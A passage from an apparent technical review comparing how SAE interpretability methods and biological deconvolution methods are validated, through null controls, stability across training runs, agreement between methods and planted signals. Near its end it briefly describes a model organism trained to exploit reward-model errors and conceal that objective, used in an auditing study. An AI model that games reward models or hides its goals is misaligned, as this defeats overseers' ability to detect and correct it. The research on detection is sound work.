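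Purified samples provide a similar check, and White and colleagues used them to measure spillover in the DREAM Challenge. In another benchmark, *omnideconv*, CIBERSORTx assigned 46% of the signal from purified CD8 T cells to other cell types, including 18% to natural killer cells. The permutation test would not detect this error, because it tests for the presence of any immune cell, and a pure sample of T cells should easily pass.

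### Freezing part of an SAE at random

Korznikov and colleagues designed three null controls for SAEs. Each control keeps either the encoder or the decoder at or near its random starting values and trains the rest as usual:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random start.
- The frozen encoder keeps the directions along which the latents read the activation, so training can change only their thresholds and the decoder.
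- The soft-frozen decoder lets each latent's direction move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. After every training step, the program pulls back any direction that has gone too far.

An observation during ordinary training led Korznikov and colleagues to the soft-frozen version. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. They suspected that SAEs fit activations mainly by making small adjustments to random directions. The remaining 95% of training could still matter, because learning rare features hardly changes explained variance.

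They trained the controls and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, with the same settings and data order. Most of the results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where each SAE had 73,728 latents. They repeated the experiment on layer 19 of that model and on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B.

The best control came close to the trained SAE on every score: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing with RAVEL. Latents from the controls had descriptions as specific as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

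No single control did this well on everything, however. These are the averages over three training runs for the BatchTopK design at layer 12, with about 160 latents active at a time:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
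| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder's directions also contain some information about the real activations, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance was 0.43 instead of 0.57.

### How meaningless are the controls?

Each control still learns a lot from the model's activations, and this may include what a score measures. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when the latents are active, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so it is a weak null for these two scores. Likewise, shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing in Chanin's audit.

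The frozen encoder is the appropriate null here, and it did noticeably worse than the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE's average was 0.90. In probing, where guessing scores 0.50, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the frozen encoder 0.64. Both tests therefore distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, though the gap in probing is smaller than one would hope. The frozen encoder's remaining success probably comes from the language model. If the model gives similar activations to words with similar uses, the tokens furthest along even a random direction may have something in common. Probing also picks the best of 73,728 latents, and some random directions will point slightly towards the concept by chance.

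The 0.8 limit also lets a latent turn a long way towards a feature of the model. A direction can keep 0.8 of its random start and add 0.6 of any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If the added direction is a feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out learning the feature's exact direction but not this partial alignment.

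Under a tighter limit of 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31 of a new direction, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, so the freedom to move did matter for reconstruction. But probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The small drop in causal editing is a serious problem for RAVEL, which does use the decoder's directions and was the best candidate for an independent measurement in the previous section. RAVEL can swap many latents at once, so a large set of wrong directions may together produce a correct edit.

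RAVEL could hardly have separated the trained SAEs from the controls at layer 19. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, an average of 0.5. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the near tie mostly shows that none of the edits worked well.

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the controls "match" trained SAEs is too strong. They made 30 comparisons, covering two SAE designs, three layers and five versions of the controls. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at single-latent probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. With only three runs of each SAE, the other comparisons could easily have missed a small but real advantage.

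They also consider the objection that SAEs might represent concepts with groups of latents rather than single latents. To test this, they compared probes that use five latents, and the best control scored 3.0% to 7.9% below the trained SAE. They consider this gap small, but it was larger than the gap with one latent in five of the six pairings of design and layer, which slightly favours the objection.

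A null control shows how a meaningless decomposition scores, but not how a perfect one would. If a perfect SAE would score 0.73 on single-latent probing, a trained SAE at 0.72 is almost perfect and the test has very little range. If a perfect SAE would score 0.95, the trained one is barely better than a random one. Nobody can train a perfect SAE on Gemma, but in Chanin's synthetic tests some standard scores did not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. The gaps are therefore most likely narrow because the metrics discriminate poorly. The experiment does not show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

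### SAEs trained on a random model

Another kind of control randomizes the language model and trains the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. They also used the models as they were before training.

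A further control used a trained model but replaced a token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared. The word "bank", for example, had a different vector at each occurrence, so the model could not recognize it.

Heap and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on all these models and scored automated descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. Their scorer judged whether marked tokens in a text had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for the noise control were close to chance.

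The noise control shows that the scorer does not give high scores to everything. The latents from random models must therefore follow some real regularity in the text, and the simplest candidate is token identity. A random network still converts the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "bank" that is easy to describe and predict.

A short calculation shows why random weights need not destroy sparse structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, Σ cᵢfᵢ. Multiplying it by a random matrix M gives

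M(Σ cᵢfᵢ) = Σ cᵢ(Mfᵢ)

Only the directions change, not the coefficients, so the output is as sparse a sum as the input. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may add sparse structure. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, and SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as the output from sparse data. They leave open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in transformers.

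They then looked for a measure that would separate trained models from random ones, and tried the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. A latent that is active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. But high entropy alone does not show that a latent is meaningful, since it was also high in the noise control, where the descriptions failed. A latent is better evidence of something the model learned if its activity is spread over many tokens and it is also easy to describe.

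Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues found the same tendency in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where most concepts are rare and so already sparse in the input. The type of score may also matter. The chess study compared latents with the state of the board, which takes some computation to derive from a list of moves, whereas a latent that detects a single word can get a high interpretability score.

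Korznikov and colleagues cite the result as evidence that SAEs find spurious features. Heap and colleagues are more cautious. A random network does carry information about its input, so an SAE that finds single-token latents in it may be describing it correctly. They claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show that SAEs learn more from trained networks than from random ones, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

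### Controls for a new decomposition

Each kind of control removes a different explanation for a good score:

| Control | What it makes random or removes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in place of the token embeddings | The identity of the tokens | The scorer gives high marks to anything |
| Random model weights | Everything the model learned | The latents reflect only the text and the architecture |
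| Frozen encoder | When each latent is active | Random readings are enough for descriptions and probes |
| Frozen or soft-frozen decoder | What each latent adds to the activation | Random directions are enough for reconstruction and editing |
| Text without the concept | The concept in the latent's label | The latent responds to something that usually accompanies the concept |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their controls alongside any new SAE design, with the same data and settings, and using several random seeds where possible. They advise comparing the gaps between the new SAE and the controls on each score instead of looking for a single pass or fail.

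SAE researchers cannot copy CIBERSORT's 500 repetitions. Those take under two seconds each, but an SAE in the frozen-baseline experiment took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so 500 null SAEs would take 250 days. But a single frozen encoder supplies tens of thousands of null latents. About 30% of those tested scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so a trained latent with a score of 0.75 is not remarkable. An auditor could compare every latent of interest with the distribution of null scores, much as xCell compares a sample with mixtures that lack the cell type.

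The last control in the table is the closest to xCell's null. For a supposed deception latent, the control text should contain no deception but as much as possible of what usually accompanies it, such as talk of secrets, fictional crimes and honest mistakes. The test that exposed supposed reasoning latents was similar, inserting typical reasoning words into ordinary text. Only this last control could catch a consistent but wrong latent. For example, a latent that blends refusal and formality could easily outperform every random baseline. Testing it on formal text without refusals would reveal the error, but only a researcher who already suspected formality would think to try that.

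## Is agreement between methods or training runs evidence?

Besides running null controls, researchers can repeat an analysis and see whether the same parts come back, which again requires no answer key. They can change the random start, the method or the data, and each kind of repetition leaves some errors in place:

| What changes | What stays the same | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Method and data | Anything that the method's objective favours, such as absorption |
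| Method | Data, and often reference profiles and assumptions | Noise in the data and mistakes in whatever the methods share |
| Data | Method | The method's own bias |

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two estimates of the same proportion differ by 20 percentage points, at least one is wrong by 10 points or more, but two identical estimates may both be wrong by any amount.

### Choosing the number of parts

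NMF starts from random values and may end at a different solution each time. The user must also choose how many parts it finds. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, used the variation between runs to choose this number. For each candidate number, they ran NMF repeatedly, typically 20 to 100 times, and assigned every sample to the part with the largest weight in that sample. They then built a consensus matrix, which gives the share of runs that grouped each pair of samples together. If the grouping is stable, every entry is close to 0 or 1.

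They summarized this matrix with the cophenetic correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two distances over all pairs of samples. The first distance is one minus the pair's consensus entry. The second is the height at which the two samples first join in a tree built by repeatedly joining the closest samples or groups, where the distance between two groups is the average distance between their members.

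In an invented example with four samples, all ten runs with two parts put A with B and C with D. The distances are 0 within the groups and 1 between them, the tree reproduces them exactly, and the correlation is 1. With three parts, six runs put A with B and four put B with C, and each remaining sample is in its own group. The distance is now 0.4 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 1 for every other pair. The tree joins A and B at 0.4, adds C at (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, and adds D at 1. This changes two of the six distances, and the correlation drops to 0.88. Brunet and colleagues chose numbers of parts at which the coefficient begins to fall, which is two in this example.

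Brunet and colleagues tested the procedure on 38 bone marrow samples from patients with acute leukaemia. The groupings were stable with two, three and four parts but less stable with five. Two parts separated myeloid from lymphoblastic leukaemia. Three parts also divided the lymphoblastic samples into B-cell and T-cell types, with two of the 38 samples misplaced. Four parts produced another stable group, but the researchers could not say what it meant biologically.

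Groupings can be reproducible at more than one number of parts. In 34 medulloblastomas, they were reproducible with two, three and five parts but not with four. Only the five-part solution had a group made up almost entirely of desmoplastic tumours, a type that pathologists recognize under the microscope. *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* describes the usual rule as choosing the smallest number of parts at which the coefficient starts to fall. Following that rule would have meant stopping before the dip at four and missing the desmoplastic group. The same paper describes an alternative, which is to plot reconstruction error against the number of parts and look for a bend in the curve.

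### Stable answers that are wrong

The cophenetic correlation can indicate groups where there are none. The paper on *M3C*, a program for consensus clustering, reports that the coefficient selected two clusters in simulated data that had none. It attributes this to the lack of a null control, since the procedure never checks how stable the groups would be in data without structure.

The coefficient can also miss instability. Suppose that, in the three-part example, the four remaining runs had put C with D instead of B with C. The distances would be 0.4 for A and B, 0.6 for C and D, and 1 for all other pairs. A tree can reproduce these distances exactly, so the coefficient would be 1 even though no pair of samples stays together reliably. A researcher therefore needs to check the consensus matrix too.

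A further problem for deconvolution is that the procedure tests how samples group, not whether the parts are the same. *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* objects that two parts can produce four groups of samples if some samples contain both. Assigning each sample to its largest part also discards most of what a biologist wants to know about a mixture. For example, if neutrophils dominate every blood sample, every run will put all the samples in one group, however much the other parts change.

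These problems are specific to one statistic, but no measure of stability can detect a bias that affects every run. In the prefrontal-cortex benchmark, Huuki-Myers and colleagues ran Bisque and hspe with random subsets of their reference that had equal numbers of each cell type. Bisque's estimates varied less from subset to subset, but on average only hspe's estimates still correlated with the imaging data, so choosing a method by its stability would have favored the worse one.

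Absorption has the same effect in SAEs. The sparsity penalty encourages it whatever the random initialization, so runs with many different seeds may learn a similar "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short".

### When different methods agree

Biologists often run several deconvolution programs and trust a result on which they agree. In the cortex benchmark, two programs disagreed widely on one sample of cytoplasmic RNA. DWLS estimated that 16.3% was excitatory neurons, and CIBERSORTx estimated 68.8%. If both numbers estimate the same quantity, at least one is wrong by 26 percentage points or more.

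Other pairs of methods agreed closely. Over the whole dataset, the estimates from Bisque and hspe had a correlation of 0.938 with each other, and these two methods also matched the imaging data best. But the estimates from MuSiC and DWLS had a correlation of 0.886, even though they hardly matched the imaging data. Without the imaging data, a biologist would have had little reason to prefer the first pair.

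A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the true proportions have a variance of 1. Each method adds an error of variance s that it shares with the other method, and an independent error of variance u. Then

correlation between the methods = (1 + s)/(1 + s + u)

correlation of each with the truth = 1/√(1 + s + u)

With s = 2 and u = 0.2, the methods correlate at 0.94 with each other but only 0.56 with the truth. The correlations for Bisque and hspe are close to these, though imaging errors cause some of the gap in the real data.

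Methods that use the same marker genes can make the same errors. Huuki-Myers and colleagues prepared RNA from each tissue block in two ways, which should not change the estimated proportion of oligodendrocytes. Yet in whole-cell RNA, the estimate was higher with one preparation than with the other, by about 18 percentage points for DWLS and about 17 for MuSiC. Both methods used the same markers, and up to 15 of the oligodendrocyte markers gave higher readings with that preparation, so the methods agreed partly because of a laboratory artefact.

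In the DREAM Challenge, which scored methods on mixtures of known composition, White and colleagues tested whether combining many methods would cancel their errors. They ranked the samples by each method's estimates and combined the ranks. For broad cell types, the combined ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the true proportions, compared with 0.83 for CIBERSORTx, the best single method. For narrower types, it reached 0.67, compared with 0.64 for Aginome-XMU. They took the small gain as a sign that the methods do not use independent signals, despite their different algorithms.

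The consensus also included weak methods, which might seem to explain the small gain. But if n methods each have a correlation of r with the truth and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of about

r/√(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

If their errors were independent, twenty methods with a correlation of 0.65 each would reach 0.97 together. The actual consensus fell far short, so most of the error must be common to many methods. Some of it may be noise in the samples, which affects every method. The methods also have other similarities. The organizers gave all the teams the same collection of public cell profiles, most methods learned from healthy cells, and six entries in each contest used a form of non-negative least squares.

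Methods for interpreting language models can disagree just as much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two methods of finding the circuit for a task. Both methods estimate how much each component contributes to the answer. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of components for each example, and a task's circuit consisted of those kept in at least half of 1,000 examples. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas one of the methods gave circuits for two different tasks with an average overlap of 0.56.

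### When the same result returns on new data

A result can also reappear on new data because the method barely responds to the data. In the cortex benchmark, Bisque and hspe gave the most consistent neuron estimates across the six RNA preparations of each block. Bisque's consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because its estimates depend heavily on the cell-type proportions in its reference. A program that ignored the sample and returned those proportions would give the same estimate for every preparation.

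Li and Subramani found a similar problem with circuits made of large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). With one of the two methods, the task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of the components found for a single example, so the circuits were very consistent. But they were consistent because the model needs the same components for almost everything, so they were hardly specific to the task. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit.

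For single neurons, the pattern was reversed. The task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons found for a typical example, but switching it off hurt that task by 29.4 points more than switching off another task's circuit did. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE latents behaved much like circuits made of neurons. Consistency across examples is therefore not enough to identify the parts that matter for a particular behaviour, and some parts that matter rarely recur.

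### Ninety-six SAEs from different random starts

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 to find out which latents change and why. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens. All received the same data in the same order, so only their starting values differed.

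They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any latent there had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, which is an angle of at most about 46 degrees. A latent's stability is the share of the other 95 SAEs in which it reappears, so one that reappears in 76 of them has a stability of 0.8. Matching each latent to at most one other gave almost the same result.

Random directions would almost never pass this test. With 16,384 random latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of about 0.14 on average. But the threshold would also accept some blends. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for a latent that correctly represents either feature.

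The mean stability was about 0.75, but few latents were close to that average. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. Gerasimov and colleagues call these two groups stable and unstable. The unstable group levelled off at about 8% of latents as training grew to ten billion tokens.

These proportions vary between models and layers. In GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, widening the SAE from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%, but width made little difference in many other settings.

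The design of the SAE matters too, as these results for GPT-2 show:

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

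The most stable design is the one whose sparsity penalty shrinks latent values and encourages absorption. It may be stable only because the penalty pushes every run towards the same biased solution, so greater stability in this table does not imply greater accuracy.

Stability does pass a null control that automated explanations fail. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of matching thresholds. Descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found earlier.

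A stability test should also detect the soft-frozen decoder, one of the null controls from the previous section. Suppose a latent in each of two runs is 0.8 times its own random start plus 0.6 times a feature shared by both runs. The random starts are almost perpendicular, so the two latents have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the threshold. At the layer of Gemma 2 2B that Korznikov and colleagues studied most, Gerasimov's team found that 48% of the latents in an SAE of similar width were stable. Ordinary training must have moved those latents far from their random starts.

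### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still had only a small effect on explained variance and next-token prediction, while removing the stable ones harmed both much more.

The descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4% and 32%. Typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "Tro" or "Whit", while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or expressions of uncertainty. In a test with 100 descriptions, GPT-5 identified the group from the description alone with 88% accuracy.

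It would be risky for an auditor to ignore unstable latents. Any rarely active latent would be expected to have a small average effect on ordinary text, including one for a rare but dangerous behaviour. Such a latent could also be unstable even if the model does represent the behaviour, because SAEs tend to learn rare features poorly.

### A shared subspace

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the region's size by its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of directions is spread. For equal numbers of latents, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones.

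They then took the main dimensions of the unstable latents in one SAE and measured how much of the unstable latents in another SAE lay within them. These dimensions fitted the second SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as the first's. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their direction in one SAE worked about as well in others.

To test whether a shared subspace could cause the instability, the team generated activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at strength 1. SAEs recovered the 80 generic features in almost every run. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly, but together they occupied a similar subspace from run to run.

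The mechanism therefore works in a toy case, but it may not explain most unstable latents in GPT-2. Their region has an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, not two, so the mechanism could explain most of them only if that region contained many small subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Pooling latents from several runs

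If stable latents account for most of an SAE's reconstruction, a researcher could collect them from several SAEs to build a new one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across runs. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained it briefly, on about two million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. An SAE built from the latents that reappeared least often did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same brief training.

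On SAEBench, the pooled SAE scored higher than an ordinary one on single-latent probing (0.673 vs. 0.656) and automated explanations (0.850 vs. 0.818). It scored slightly lower on SCR and TPP, the two tests that Chanin advises researchers to stop using. Some of these differences are close to the random variation that Chanin measured on another SAE, so the safest conclusion is that pooling did no obvious harm.

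During the brief training, some of the pooled latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

Selecting the most frequent latents has the same limit as the DREAM consensus. It removes accidents of a single run, but it keeps any absorbed latent that appears in every run. It also discards rare latents that appear in only a few runs. Gadgil and colleagues (2025) instead proposed combining independently trained SAEs into an ensemble. An ensemble that keeps every latent would give an auditor more chances to find a rare feature, but also more false leads to check.

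### Stable directions and unstable codes

Two SAEs with the same directions may still represent the same activation differently. As the second section showed, a feature that points midway between two others can produce the same activation as the pair, so two SAEs that both contain all three directions could differ in which latents are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that such cases exist even when every latent is in use. They recommend measuring the stability of the directions and of the active latents separately.

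They also tried to make SAEs more reproducible by changing the top-k design in three ways. The first change, AbsTopK, allows latent values to be negative, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. The second adds a penalty that keeps latents nearly at right angles to each other if they are likely to be active together. The third replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps.

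Nelson and colleagues trained several copies of each version on synthetic activations with 4,096 features and on activations from Pythia-160M. With 40 latents active at a time, the copies agreed as follows. The number of shared active latents is calculated from the average overlap they report.

| Design | Synthetic: cosine of matched directions | Synthetic: shared active latents | Pythia: cosine of matched directions | Pythia: shared active latents |
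|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 8 of 40 | 0.81 | 23 of 40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 26 of 40 | 0.87 | 31 of 40 |
| With angle penalty | 0.93 | 26 of 40 | 0.86 | 28 of 40 |
| With penalty and five-step encoder | 1.00 | 40 of 40 | 0.80 | 22 of 40 |

The full version was almost perfectly reproducible on synthetic data. On Pythia, however, it was slightly less reproducible than the ordinary TopK SAE, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the more complex encoder is harder to train. The synthetic test also favoured their changes, because its features could have negative strengths, which the ordinary TopK SAE handles poorly.

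In the Pythia results, two SAEs of the ordinary design found similar directions overall, but on a typical token they agreed on only a little over half of the active latents. This matters for anyone who uses an SAE to describe a single response.

### How much does more data help?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used a stricter matching rule than Gerasimov's team. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

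For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met this criterion rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For a standard SAE, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with fewer tokens. Stopping training when the reconstruction error levels off could therefore leave latents that more data would still change.

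Agreement looks higher under a looser rule, which requires only that the encoder and decoder pairings give a latent the same partner. With only 5 million tokens, 67% of the BatchTopK latents met this rule. But two latents can be each other's best available partner and still have little in common. In one such pair from a standard SAE, an automated description linked the first latent to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

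Even the strict figures may overestimate reproducibility. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both SAEs, out of thousands of possible positions. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random values. If they started from the same values, some of their agreement came from those values and not from the data.

More data alone does not guarantee that training runs will agree. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples will converge on the same latents if training succeeds, the objective has only one best set of latents, and certain other conditions hold. If several sets are equally good, different runs can keep producing different ones however much data is used.

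### Does a true decomposition have to be stable?

Nelson and colleagues call reproducibility a "bare minimum" for interpreting a model. They argue that if two SAEs give different accounts of the model's mechanism, at most one can be correct. This follows if the model has a single list of true features and each latent is supposed to be one of them. In that case, an SAE that finds different latents in every run cannot reliably find that list.

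But a concept may occupy several dimensions and have no preferred directions within them. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with all hours equally common. An SAE could describe the circle with three latents 120 degrees apart, pointing to midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Another run could produce latents pointing to 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Because the second set is a rotation of the first, both fit the data equally well, and which one a run finds depends only on its random start. The closest latents in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as a match. Yet both SAEs have found the same plane, which is what the model uses. Bhalla and colleagues argued similarly in 2026 that a concept with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of latents.

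In this example, the "midnight" latent is not a unit of the model, as its instability suggests, but it is not noise either. The researcher should test whether the plane reappears, and then study or edit the plane as a whole.

Instability alone doesn't show that a concept has no preferred directions, however. In the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the plane contained 20 distinct features, and the SAEs simply failed to separate them. The activations still held information about the individual features. Suppose an activation contains some generic features, which the SAE reconstructs correctly, and one feature g from the plane, which the SAE replaces with a wrong contribution ĝ. Adding this contribution back to the reconstruction error gives

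a − â + ĝ ≈ g

Gerasimov and colleagues calculated this for activations with a single active unstable latent and grouped the results into clusters. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the original latents did. On the circle of hours, the same calculation would give points spread evenly around the circle, with no clusters.

The method is not yet practical for a language model. It requires knowing how many features the subspace contains, which the team knew only because it had created them. Retraining the encoder with the corrected directions held fixed also did not improve the reconstruction. But unlike the instability of the latents, the distribution of activations within a reproducible subspace can provide evidence about whether the subspace contains separate features.

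## Can a decomposition find something deliberately planted in a model?

If every training run misses the same feature, comparing the runs will not reveal the omission. Researchers can instead plant a direction in a model's activations, or train a hidden behaviour into the model, and check whether a method finds it. Biologists similarly use spike-ins to measure detection limits.

### A dose-response test for directions

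To plant a direction, a researcher would record a model's activations on ordinary text, choose a direction v of length one, and add it at strength s to a random share p of the tokens:

a′ = a + s v

The researcher would then train a new SAE on the altered activations and look for v among its latents. Repeating this at different doses (values of s and p) would show how recovery depends on dose. Nobody seems to have published this experiment on real activations, though parts of the design exist.

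The most similar experiment is in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). It takes directions from a published SAE for Gemma 3 270M, keeps a set with cosines below 0.2 between them, adds them up to make artificial activations, and trains new SAEs on the result. The directions are fairly realistic, but the mixtures are not, because every feature is active on 20% of samples, independently of the others. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) provides a template for the grid of doses. It sorts 1,024 synthetic features into four groups by how often and how strongly they are active, and scores recovery separately for each group. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which also uses synthetic data, sets demanding criteria for recovery. A latent must have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the true direction or, when the test concerns activity, an F1 of at least 0.8 with the feature.

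The training objective suggests what the results might look like. Suppose v is at right angles to everything else in the activations. Leaving it out adds s² to the squared error on each planted token. Coding it with its own latent under a sparsity penalty λ costs λs − λ²/4 instead, once the usual shrinkage is included. The average saving per token is therefore

p (s − λ/2)²

when s is above λ/2, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.2, a direction at strength 0.1 or less would not be worth a latent however common it was. Above that level, frequency can make up for strength, but at a poor rate. A direction at strength 0.2 would have to occur 81 times as often as one at strength 1 to save as much. Whether the SAE learns it also depends on how much the same latent could save elsewhere, which is why the experiment is needed.

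The test need not take much compute, because one training run can cover many combinations of frequency and strength. Five frequencies, from one token in a hundred to one in a million, and four strengths, with ten directions for each combination, make 200 directions. Together they would add only about 0.44 active features to the average token. In 500 million tokens, the rarest directions would each appear about 500 times. The detection limit at a given strength could be the lowest frequency for which the SAE recovers at least nine of the ten directions, both at that frequency and at every higher one. As a control, the researcher would look for the same 200 directions in an SAE trained on the unaltered activations, in case some of them were already there.

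Planting directions drawn uniformly at random would make the test too easy. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a uniformly random direction may be easy to detect because the activations normally vary little along it. Drawing the directions with the same covariance as the activations would be fairer. Some should also lie close to existing latents, just as the DREAM organizers tested closely related cell types.

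Planting directions at random also leaves out the dependence between them that causes absorption. A researcher could create that dependence by planting one direction on 1% of tokens and a second on a fifth of those tokens. If the second direction's latent absorbed the first direction, the first direction's latent would not activate on that fifth. Its F1 would still be 0.89, as in the earlier absorption example, which is above the threshold of 0.8. The test should therefore report recall separately on the tokens that contain both directions.

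Even in a well-designed test, the researcher plants a direction, so finding it cannot show that the model's own features are directions. Failing to find it is more informative. If an SAE misses directions planted on one token in 100,000, there is little reason to trust it with natural features that are equally rare and no stronger. Such a failure seems likely, since SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on synthetic data with unequal frequencies found few features outside the most common ones. But to apply such results to deception, an auditor would need to know how often and how strongly a deception feature is active.

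### The 2025 auditing game

Researchers who train a behaviour into a model don't have to choose a direction for it, because training determines how the network represents the behaviour. They call such a model a model organism. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained one to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

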